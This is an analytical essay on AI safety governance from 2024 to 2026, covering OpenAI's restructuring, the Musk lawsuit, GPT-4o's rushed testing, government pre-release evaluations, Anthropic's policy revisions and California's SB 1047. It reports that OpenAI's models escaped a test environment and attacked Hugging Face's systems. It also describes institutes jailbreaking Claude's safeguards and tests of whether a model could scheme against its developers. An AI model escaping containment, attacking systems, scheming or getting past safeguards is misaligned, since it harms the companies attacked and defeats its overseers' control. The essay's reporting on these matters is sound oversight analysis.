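| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit's board | Corporation's board, with the nonprofit as a minority shareholder | Corporation's board, with directors the nonprofit appoints and a nonprofit committee that can halt releases |
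| Mission and profit | Mission first | Directors balance the two | Only the mission on safety and security, a balance on everything else |
| Investors' returns | Capped | No mention of caps | No caps |
| AGI | For the nonprofit to govern | No special rule | No special rule |
| Promise to stop and help a safer rival | Yes | No mention | Yes, in the Charter |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | About $130 billion, or 26%, plus a right to more shares |

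The outcome provides clearly stronger safety oversight than the 2024 plan, but weaker oversight than the 2019 structure. It improves on both by giving the safety committee's powers firmer backing. In September 2024 those powers rested only on an unpublished board resolution. OpenAI must now give the committee a right of approval by contract, and must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

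OpenAI has not publicly defined what counts as a safety and security issue. The category clearly includes a decision to halt a model's release, but it might not include lobbying against a safety law, which could affect the public just as much. On issues outside the category, the directors may balance the mission against profit, as they would have under the original plan.

When the deal closed, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the corporation's directors is a weak check if its own directors would have to dismiss themselves. Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had no record of standing up to the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported similar doubts among experts and advocates.

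Shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carried one vote and the nonprofit voted its 26% against removal, about nine-tenths of the other 74% would have to vote for it. That would be difficult to arrange, but shareholders might try if a director repeatedly blocked profitable releases.

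The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the corporation's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. *Not For Private Gain* warns that this could make the nonprofit favour speed when caution would be better. The nonprofit also stood to gain from enormous profits under the old caps, but without a deadline.

By September 2026, OpenAI had still not named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had until late October to do so. The two directors who joined in July sit on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

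That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that the safety committee, which has the power to halt a release, will oversee the company's investigation. It has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier failures that led to the attack.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk cofounded OpenAI and gave it $38 million. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. The case was decided on whether he had sued in time, so it produced no ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

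In May 2026, nine jurors sided with OpenAI, finding that Musk had waited too long to sue. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot (Fortune, 2026).

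The law limits how long a person can wait to sue, and the limit depends on the kind of claim. For Musk's three claims, the cutoff dates were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jurors decided that any harm to him had happened before those dates. Microsoft, which Musk accused of helping OpenAI, won for the same reason.

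The jurors answered only the questions about time limits and did not rule on the accusations themselves, according to the verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) examined. Both sides have claimed more than the jury decided. OpenAI's lawyer said the jurors had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", according to Daily Journal. Musk wrote that the question was only when, not whether, Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

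Musk announced that he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI has also brought an appeal there, but in a separate lawsuit about trade secrets.

In 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees also offered the court a brief arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that giving it up would betray the mission. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, critics of the restructuring made the related legal argument that OpenAI had an enforceable duty to favour the public's interests over investors'. The jury's finding on timing resolved neither argument. The arguments had more effect outside the courtroom, since the attorneys general imposed a version of the duty to the public for safety decisions.

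### The word "safely" in OpenAI's mission

OpenAI's nonprofit reportedly dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. Writing in Fortune (2026), Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor who studies how nonprofits answer to the public, objected that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's now mentions safety. He concluded that "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

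The change in wording was less sudden than it seems. OpenAI dates the current wording, "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", to 2019. It then added that it would do this "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", so safety had already moved from the goal to the method. The tax filing left out that addition. OpenAI also submitted the filing in 2025 at the earliest, because nonprofits file their returns after the tax year ends. The filing is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's commitment to safety eroded in 2024.

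The mission's wording has become more important since the restructuring, because the attorneys general require the corporation's directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. This rule keeps shareholders' profits out of the decision, but a mission that does not mention safety gives directors little guidance on how much risk to accept. They could argue, for example, that releasing a powerful model early benefits humanity because it speeds up medical research.

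The Charter partly fills this gap because it includes long-term safety among its principles and the corporation has agreed to follow it. But OpenAI did not write the Charter's promises into the corporation's certificate of incorporation, which would have made them legally binding.

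## Safety testing and written policies across the industry

A board committee that can halt a release needs sound test results before the release date. In May 2024, two weeks before OpenAI set up its committee, staff had only about a week to test a new model, GPT-4o, for catastrophic risks. Other developers loosened some safety commitments and added others that year. Anthropic allowed itself longer gaps between tests, while Google DeepMind published its first frontier safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic also began to let US government experts test their models before release.

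### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which can take in text, audio, images and video, on 13 May 2024, five months after publishing its Preparedness Framework. The framework barred the release of any model rated above medium risk, and GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply it.

The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

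In October, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that, according to one source, testing lasted nine days and staff worked more than 20 hours a day. OpenAI had picked 13 May because Google was due to present its own AI features the next day. The safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not change.

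OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners", although the launch had been stressful, and that it had held back some audio and video features to continue its safety work. A member of the Preparedness team, who spoke anonymously but took the company's side, said he had warned executives in April that time would be tight. They had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He said the team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that it was "just not the best way to do it".

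The two sides disagree about whether the team finished. According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI had not entirely completed or verified the testing by launch day, although the team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. Both accounts could be true if the team had run every test but not checked all the results.

OpenAI probably did not violate the literal terms of its framework, which sets no minimum number of days for testing. The fallback plan was a safeguard, because it gave the company an older model to launch on 13 May if the new version failed. But it could work only if a hurried team noticed the problem and executives were then willing to launch the older model.

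The rush also weakened the next check. The Preparedness team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

### The dispute over persuasion

The framework's persuasion category covers a model's ability to change what people believe or do. Kahn and colleagues report that, after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold and told coworkers it might deserve a "high" rating. If the researcher was right, OpenAI had broken its own rules by releasing the model.

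OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests and that medium was the correct score. It added that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. This point is weak, because people who come to believe something false after a chatbot persuades them are unlikely to report it as a safety incident.

OpenAI published its evidence in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, twelve weeks after the launch. The researchers had fixed their thresholds in advance, which makes it harder to adjust them to suit the results. To test text, they measured how far people's political opinions moved after reading articles written by GPT-4o or using chatbots it powered. They compared the AI articles with articles by professional writers. Overall, the AI material was no more persuasive than the human material, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.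 This put GPT-4o just above the threshold between low and medium risk.

OpenAI tested how persuasive the voice version of GPT-4o was on more than 3,800 people. Its recorded clips moved opinions 78% as much as clips of a human speaker, and its conversations moved them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, hardly any of the effect remained. OpenAI rated the voice version low risk for persuasion.

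These results fit a medium rating much better than a high one, but they do not settle the dispute. They come from tests that OpenAI accepts, while the researcher's warning came from tests it rejects. An outsider would need both sets of results to judge whether the later method was flawed.

In the other three categories, GPT-4o was far below the thresholds for a higher risk rating. With ten attempts at each task, it solved 19% of high-school hacking challenges, none of the college-level ones and 1% of the professional ones. It never completed a full self-replication task in 100 trials. Hasty testing does little harm when a model is this far from a threshold, since even a large error wouldn't change the rating. GPT-4o's persuasion score, however, had already crossed one threshold.

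OpenAI also had more than 100 outside testers examine GPT-4o, starting in early March, so testing was not limited to the week in May. However, two independent research groups, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model only after OpenAI had released the text version, so their work could inform later decisions about it but not the decision to launch. METR tested whether GPT-4o could complete long tasks by itself. Apollo tested whether it could scheme against its developers, which Apollo thought unlikely.

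### What developers had promised the UK

Independent testing before release was already a political issue. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK had launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The summit ended with what the UK Government (2023) called a "ground-breaking plan" for governments to help test models before and after release.

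In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given the institute early access to their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with it before release, according to a newsletter summary of the report by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Anthropic had by then released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful publicly available model.

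Whether these companies broke a promise depends on which account of the summit one believes. The official statement from the session, UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is vague. It says that the companies and governments recognised the importance of working together on testing and hoped to put this into practice. No company explicitly promised to give the institute its next model.

A week later, ministers described a firmer agreement. In UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they told legislators that companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to let the institute test models before release. The companies may have agreed to more in private than they signed in public, or ministers may have overstated a loose understanding. Either way, the companies ignored the spirit of the summit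 for several months, but the public text is too weak to prove a breach.

The institute was also new, and its first goal was to build a testing process in time for models due in 2024, so it may have caused part of the delay. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the UK approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and called for more attention to the specific settings where people use them. On this view, early access would have solved only part of the problem.

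Anthropic changed course within two months of Politico's report. Before releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it let UK AISI test a nearly final version, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the release, welcomed the testing as better than nothing but said the institute had probably received only shallow access. Anthropic had described its techniques for overcoming the model's refusals as internal. A tester without such techniques might conclude that a model cannot do something dangerous when it is only refusing to. Users, who have far more time, might later find a way past the refusals.

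### Agreements with the US institute

On 29 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which the Biden administration had set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models before and after their release, study their risks with the companies, and work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements.

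The agreements went further than the Bletchley statement because they named the companies, the institute and the stage at which it would get access. But Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they were not legally binding.

The two institutes soon jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, which OpenAI released in full on 5 December. Staff at each institute ran their own tests and compared results.

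They covered three areas for both models:

- **Hacking.** The models tried to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems built for the purpose.
- **Biology.** They answered practical research questions, sometimes with the help of specialist software.
- **Software and AI development.** They wrote code and tried to make other AI models faster or more accurate.

For Claude, the institutes also tried to break the safeguards that stop the model from answering harmful requests.

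The institutes compared each new model with several already on the market. If a model is about as capable as one that the public has used for months without disaster, it probably adds little danger. The table shows the main results from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best rival" means the highest score among the older models in that test.

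| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving AI models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model was a large advance in these areas. The clearest improvement was on the public hacking challenges, where o1 solved three cryptography problems that no other model had. Many of the smaller differences fall within the margin of error. o1's score on the UK hacking challenges is also uncertain, because the longer technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%, which would put o1 level with the best of the other models.

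US AISI gave each model ten attempts at every hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This makes sense for hacking, since an attacker can keep trying until something works. Scoring this way raised o1's success rate to 45%, from an average of 35% on a single attempt.

In biology, both models mostly performed about as well as their rivals. Claude scored well below human experts on most types of question, but when US AISI gave it specialist software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A test of the model alone would not have shown this, and anyone who wanted to misuse the model could have given it similar tools. UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

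Government testing also drew on specialists whom a company would find hard to hire. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency helped with the hacking tests for o1, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

### Whether the results could stop a release

The institutes had no power to block either model. They shared their findings with the companies before release, and the companies decided what to do. In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said that the results did not indicate whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release".

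US AISI tested Claude's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They worked in most cases. UK AISI also used private methods of its own and found that it could routinely get around the safeguards, but Anthropic still released the model.

That decision is easier to defend than it sounds. Jailbreaks also worked on other companies' models, and NIST noted that a developer can prevent misuse in other ways. Anthropic's policy required only models at ASL-3 or above to withstand determined experts, and the company still placed its models at ASL-2. The result was therefore consistent with the company's rules, though it showed how much work would remain if a future model reached ASL-3.

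The institutes also had limited time with each model. The version of o1 they received lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public release. It also had trouble using software tools, which may have lowered its scores. The institutes changed their software to help o1 recover from errors, but software better adapted to the model might have helped more.

The public also could not use the findings to object before the models were released, because NIST published the Claude results four weeks after the release and the o1 results thirteen days after. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) confirms that the institutes tested the model but omits their findings. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also confirms the joint testing and mentions a separate assessment by METR.

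Government access to models before release improved during 2024. In April, Politico reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had given UK AISI a model before release. By December, each company had given two governments a model before release. The improvement depended partly on the US administration in office, since NIST presented the work as building on Biden's executive order and the White House commitments. It also reached only some companies, as the August agreements did not cover Meta, one of the three developers named in Politico's report.

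### Anthropic's policy, before and after October 2024

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 15 October 2024. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it described the new version as "more flexible and nuanced" and said it was keeping its central promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

The table compares the clauses that critics discussed most.

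| | First version, September 2023 | New version, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing as models grow | After every fourfold increase in effective compute | The same |
| Testing over time | Every three months | After six months of accumulated improvements |
| Early signs of self-replication | A model that passes half the tasks reaches ASL-3 | A "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and faster preparation |
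| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trains an ASL-3 model | Thresholds for particular abilities, one of which may require ASL-4 security |

#### Longer gaps between tests

Developers can make a model more capable without making it larger, through further training, better prompts and new software tools. Regular retesting is meant to catch these improvements. In May 2024, Anthropic said in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that it retested its most capable model every three months for this reason, but in October it extended the interval to six months.

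Anthropic said that a three-month schedule made teams spend time on frequent tests instead of better ones. This is plausible, because a careful test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might take months to design, and a rushed one could be falsely reassuring, as critics of the GPT-4o launch had feared. Still, a model that became dangerous just after a test could now go unexamined for nearly six months instead of three.

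Stein-Perlman, in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, objected to the wording as well as the length. The policy said Anthropic would "routinely" check whether a model had improved enough to need a full assessment, but did not say how often. In the discussion that followed, one participant accepted that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months between checks, but complained that vague clauses made it harder to state what the company had committed to and compare it with other developers. Stein-Perlman also published the post on another forum as *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, where he set the old three-month clause beside the new one.

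#### A threshold becomes a checkpoint

The self-replication clause changed more. A result that once triggered ASL-3 safeguards automatically now only requires the company to investigate further and speed up its preparations.

A critic in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* found the policy's added flexibility unsettling and thought Anthropic had not explained it. The critic asked why the company needed more flexibility after a year of experience, when it presumably knew more about the risks, and what would lead to firmer commitments if more knowledge did not.

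Anthropic broadly answered that it had learned which of its early rules were badly designed. In the new policy, it wrote that managing risk in such a fast-moving field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". "Proportional" means that safeguards should match the danger. A model that passes simple self-replication tests might still be unable to keep itself running outside a laboratory, and requiring expensive safeguards for it could waste effort that safety researchers needed elsewhere. "Exportable" means that other companies should be able to copy the policy, which they are less likely to do if it imposes large costs for little benefit.

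Anthropic may have been right that the old threshold was too low, but it could have replaced it with a higher one that still triggered safeguards automatically. Switching to a checkpoint was the clearest loosening in the text, because it left the company to decide later, probably under commercial pressure, whether safeguards were needed, which the first version had already settled.

#### What counts as ASL-4

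In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training a model at ASL-3. The promise was meant to stop the company from reaching one level without knowing how to recognize the next.

Anthropic's new policy tied safeguards to particular abilities. If a model could significantly help a person with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it would need ASL-3 safeguards. If it could do complex AI research on its own, it would need stronger security, possibly at ASL-4 or above. Anthropic had named one ability that could require ASL-4 but had not set out the full safeguards for that level.

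This wasn't a breach in 2024, because no Anthropic model had reached ASL-3. When the company first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model in May 2025, critics claimed that it still had not defined ASL-4. A defender of the company replied that its latest policy contained two ASL-4 thresholds. That reply covered only the abilities that put a model at a level, while a complete definition would also cover the protections the model then needs.

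#### Admitted lapses and new checks

Anthropic also reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy and admitted a few failures. It had finished one set of tests three days late. It had been unclear about where to record changes to some provisional tests, and in some cases it had not used standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance. It judged that the failures had created little risk because its models were still well short of the thresholds.

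These failures are small and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily, although a company that reviews its own compliance has a reason to be lenient. Weak methods for drawing out a model's abilities may be the most serious of the three, since they can make a dangerous model look safe.

Other parts of the new policy were stricter. Anthropic promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and to tell the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. It also promised to let staff report possible violations anonymously, and not to use non-disparagement terms to stop them from raising safety concerns. These promises made the policy easier to enforce, although the changes to testing had reduced what it required. In 2026 Anthropic loosened the requirements much further, with safety goals that it described as "no hard commitments", as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP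 v3.0* explains.

### Google DeepMind's framework and the Seoul commitments

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's safety culture, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. It was Google's first policy of this kind, and it strengthened the industry's commitments on paper.

The framework sets out "Critical Capability Levels", abilities in autonomy, biology, hacking and AI research that could allow a model to cause severe harm if Google did not add protections. Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, compared with fourfold for Anthropic, and after every three months of further training. Google also used softer language, describing its plans as aims, and did not expect to have the framework fully in place until early 2025. The policy was tentative but still an improvement, since Google previously had none.

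Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the level at which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable and how it would keep them below that level. If the company could not do so, it was not to develop or deploy the model.

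Much of the industry had now made a promise that only a few companies had made before. The promise was also easier to check than most of the White House commitments, because it had a deadline and required a public document.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the Canadian company Cohere, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates had published theirs by the Paris summit. xAI had produced only a draft, and some signatories, including the French developer Mistral AI, had published nothing comparable.

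The deadline fell three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. A company that missed it may have lost interest because of the change in Washington, but it had already had eight months under the old policy to write a framework. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in February, when the US government was no longer asking for such documents. Meeting the deadline is evidence that a company kept its word, but the frameworks varied too much in what they required for it to be evidence of good safeguards.

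### Rules on military use

Several developers also relaxed their rules on military work in 2024. These rules limit who may use a model and for what purpose. A company can loosen them without testing its models any less, so they should be considered separately from commitments on dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI made the first change in January 2024, when it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. It still prohibited using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence company, to improve defences against drones.

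Meta's licence for its Llama models had prohibited military uses. On 4 November, the company announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use the models. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it would supply its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon.

Some people will see these decisions as a betrayal and others as a reasonable way to support a democratic government. OpenAI's change came ten months before the election. Meta's and Anthropic's came so close to it that the companies must have negotiated them while Biden was still president and the result was unknown, so all three were ready to work with the military before federal policy changed.

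### Two attempts to score the companies

In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had campaigned for a pause in training the most powerful models, published its AI Safety Index. The institute collected evidence on 42 indicators for six companies from public documents and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, including Bengio and Russell, then graded each company in six areas, among them risk assessment, present-day harms and plans for controlling much more capable systems.

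Anthropic received the highest grade, a C. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each received a D+, Zhipu AI a D, xAI a D− and Meta an F.

OpenAI and Anthropic did far better in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, where both scored at least 80%. A company can keep most of its promises and still get a poor grade in the index because it promised too little. The study checked only whether companies had documented promises that were modest to begin with, while the index's experts judged whether a company's efforts were good enough for the dangers they expected from AI. Several of these experts had warned publicly about those dangers, so they were likely to be strict.

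Like Wang and colleagues' scores, the index's grades cannot show whether safety got better or worse in 2024, because there were no earlier ones to compare. Anthropic's C, for example, could be a decline from a B or a rise from a D. A researcher could still measure the change by applying the same indicators using only documents that existed at the start of the year, many of which are still available, but this would cover only what the companies had chosen to publish.

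## Whether 2025 policy can explain later loosening

Developers loosened several commitments after federal policy turned from AI safety toward AI opportunity in January 2025. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework that April, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The new policy probably contributed, since Anthropic named the political climate among its reasons, but the evidence does not show by how much. Some of the later loosening might have happened under any government, because OpenAI had already rushed testing of a major model, dissolved its Superalignment team and planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business while Biden was still president.

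### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The effect of the policy turn is the difference between what developers did and what they would have done without it. Researchers can't observe the latter, so they have to estimate it from developers' earlier behaviour, and the estimate depends heavily on the method.

Suppose a researcher counts how often developers loosened a commitment in each half-year. In this invented example, she finds two cases in late 2023, three in early 2024, four in late 2024, and five in early 2025, after the policy changed. The earlier average was three, so a simple before-and-after comparison gives an effect of two extra cases. But the count was already rising by one every half-year. If that trend had continued, the count would have reached five even without a change of government, and the effect of the policy would be zero.

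Ignoring a pre-trend, the direction in which something was moving before an event, can also hide a real effect. If the counts had fallen from four to three to two before the policy and then risen to three, a before-and-after comparison would find no effect, because the earlier counts also average three. But if the downward trend had continued, the next count would have been one, so the policy would have caused two extra cases.

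| Invented counts before the turn | Count after | Effect against the earlier average | Effect against the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 3 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The last row differs from the first by a single case in late 2024, which changes the effect from zero to 1.3. Counts this small also vary a lot by chance. If developers loosened commitments independently of one another, at a steady average of three cases per half-year, nearly one half-year in five would still have five or more.

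Real counts would be even less reliable, because someone has to decide what to count. Anthropic lists eleven changes in its October 2024 policy revision. It lengthened the gap between tests, weakened the self-replication clause, and dropped the sixfold safety margin it had aimed for in its tests. It also stopped promising to protect its ASL-2 models against "distillation", in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But it added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and new internal reports on capabilities and safeguards. One researcher could count this revision as one loosening, another as four, and a third as none, reasoning that the additions made up for the losses.

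The cases also differ in importance. A longer interval between tests would count the same as a plan to end a charity's control of OpenAI, unless the researcher weighted them differently, and the weights would be a matter of opinion. A company that had never promised anything would get a perfect score because it had nothing to loosen. Many developers published their first safety frameworks between May 2024 and February 2025, so the count could rise after the turn just because there were more promises to weaken than before.

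A better study might compare commitments that depended on the federal government, such as letting its experts test models before release, with commitments that did not, such as Anthropic's commitment on how often to run its own tests. If the policy turn was responsible, the first group should have weakened more. This comparison would still miss a change of mood that affected every commitment equally.

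### When developers could have started to react

An estimate based on earlier behaviour works only if developers had not yet begun to react to the policy, and they had plenty of time to do so. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order "on Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024). In July 2024 the Republican Party put the promise in its platform, which called the order "dangerous" (Defense One, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the investors Marc Andreessen, who sits on Meta's board, and Ben Horowitz had discussed the proposals with Trump himself over dinner.

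If a company loosened a commitment in late 2024 only because it expected Trump to win, then the policy turn caused the loosening despite coming after it. In the invented example, removing one such case from the four in late 2024 leaves a baseline of two, three and three, and the estimated effect rises from zero to 1.3. A researcher who treats everything in 2024 as unaffected by the policy could therefore miss part of its effect.

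I doubt this matters much for the events of May 2024. The election was six months away, and a developer would have had to guess whether Trump would win, whether he would keep his promise to revoke the order, and whether revoking it would affect commitments it did not enforce. Even in July, Aaron Cooper of BSA, a trade group for software companies, told Fortune that there was "a lot of similarity" between how the Trump and Biden administrations had approached AI.

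The events of that spring also have simpler explanations. OpenAI chose GPT-4o's launch date to get ahead of Google. One person familiar with the Superalignment team said it had been short of computing power since it started in July 2023, before Biden signed the order that Trump would revoke.

The answer is less certain for events at the end of the year. The Washington Times reported that by mid-November Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fully expected Trump to repeal the order. OpenAI published its restructuring plan six weeks later. The press had reported on the plan before the election, but OpenAI could have changed the details, or how much resistance it expected, once it knew the result.

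The Biden administration was still adding to its AI policy shortly before the presidential election. On 24 October it issued a national security memorandum of nearly 40 pages, partly about AI safety, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Developers that month had to plan for either of two very different governments.

### California's failed safety bill

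Developers were watching California as well as Washington. For much of 2024, the most serious prospect of binding rules on catastrophic risk was SB 1047, a bill introduced there by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to The Verge Today's *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm, according to Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

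Google and Meta opposed the bill. The Markup (2024) quotes a letter in which Google claimed that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter against it too.

Anthropic took a middle position, offering in July to support the bill if legislators removed or changed several provisions, including broad powers to enforce the law before any harm had occurred. In mid-August Wiener dropped a planned state agency for frontier models, removed a penalty for perjury and changed the legal standard developers had to meet, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. He said he had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

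On 21 August, Anthropic and OpenAI each sent a letter about the amended bill and reached opposite conclusions. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. It wrote that some developers still had no safety framework and that nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. The bill would have required every large developer to have a framework and be honest about it, while leaving the details to the company. Courts could also have considered the framework's quality when deciding whether the developer was liable.

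OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that it supported the aim of safe development but rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. It argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It cited Biden's executive order and the US AI Safety Institute as signs that the federal government was already acting.

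Some Democrats opposed the bill, as did companies and Republicans. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly that acknowledged the amendments but still described "substantial problems" with the bill. The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. A month later Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it.

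Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and size instead of by how people used them. He argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. But he also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

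The Democratic governor's veto lowered the chance of binding rules five weeks before the presidential election. Wiener complained that developers now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". This was a slight overstatement, because Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. But a developer that had been preparing for legal duties to manage catastrophic risk could reasonably conclude that such duties were not coming soon, whoever won in November. Any loosening that followed from this conclusion began with the veto.

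The veto probably does not explain all the loosening that followed it. Anthropic's revised policy, which lengthened the gaps between tests, took effect sixteen days after the veto, but a policy of that length probably took much longer than that to write. Anthropic had also come close to endorsing the bill, which would have let the company choose its own testing schedule.

The episode also suggests how the federal turn could have done more damage than it otherwise would have. OpenAI had rejected state rules partly because federal ones were on the way, and Newsom pointed to guidance the US AI Safety Institute was developing. Four months later, Trump revoked the order behind much of the federal effort, and California had no law of its own to replace it until the state adopted SB 53 in September 2025.

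### Why the policy turn could still have mattered

Evidence that commitments were weakening before 2025 does not rule out an effect of the policy, which could have sped up the weakening. In the invented example, the rising trend predicts a count of five after the turn, so a count of eight would be three above the trend.

The policy may also have interrupted a recovery. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI's safety committee gained the authority to delay releases, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US institute test their models, and the US and UK institutes completed two joint tests. If this period was typical of where the industry was heading, the falling series in the table is a better model for it than the rising one. Under a different president, the institute might have secured longer access to each model or persuaded Meta to take part. Looking only for commitments that got worse after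 January 2025 would miss any improvements the policy prevented.

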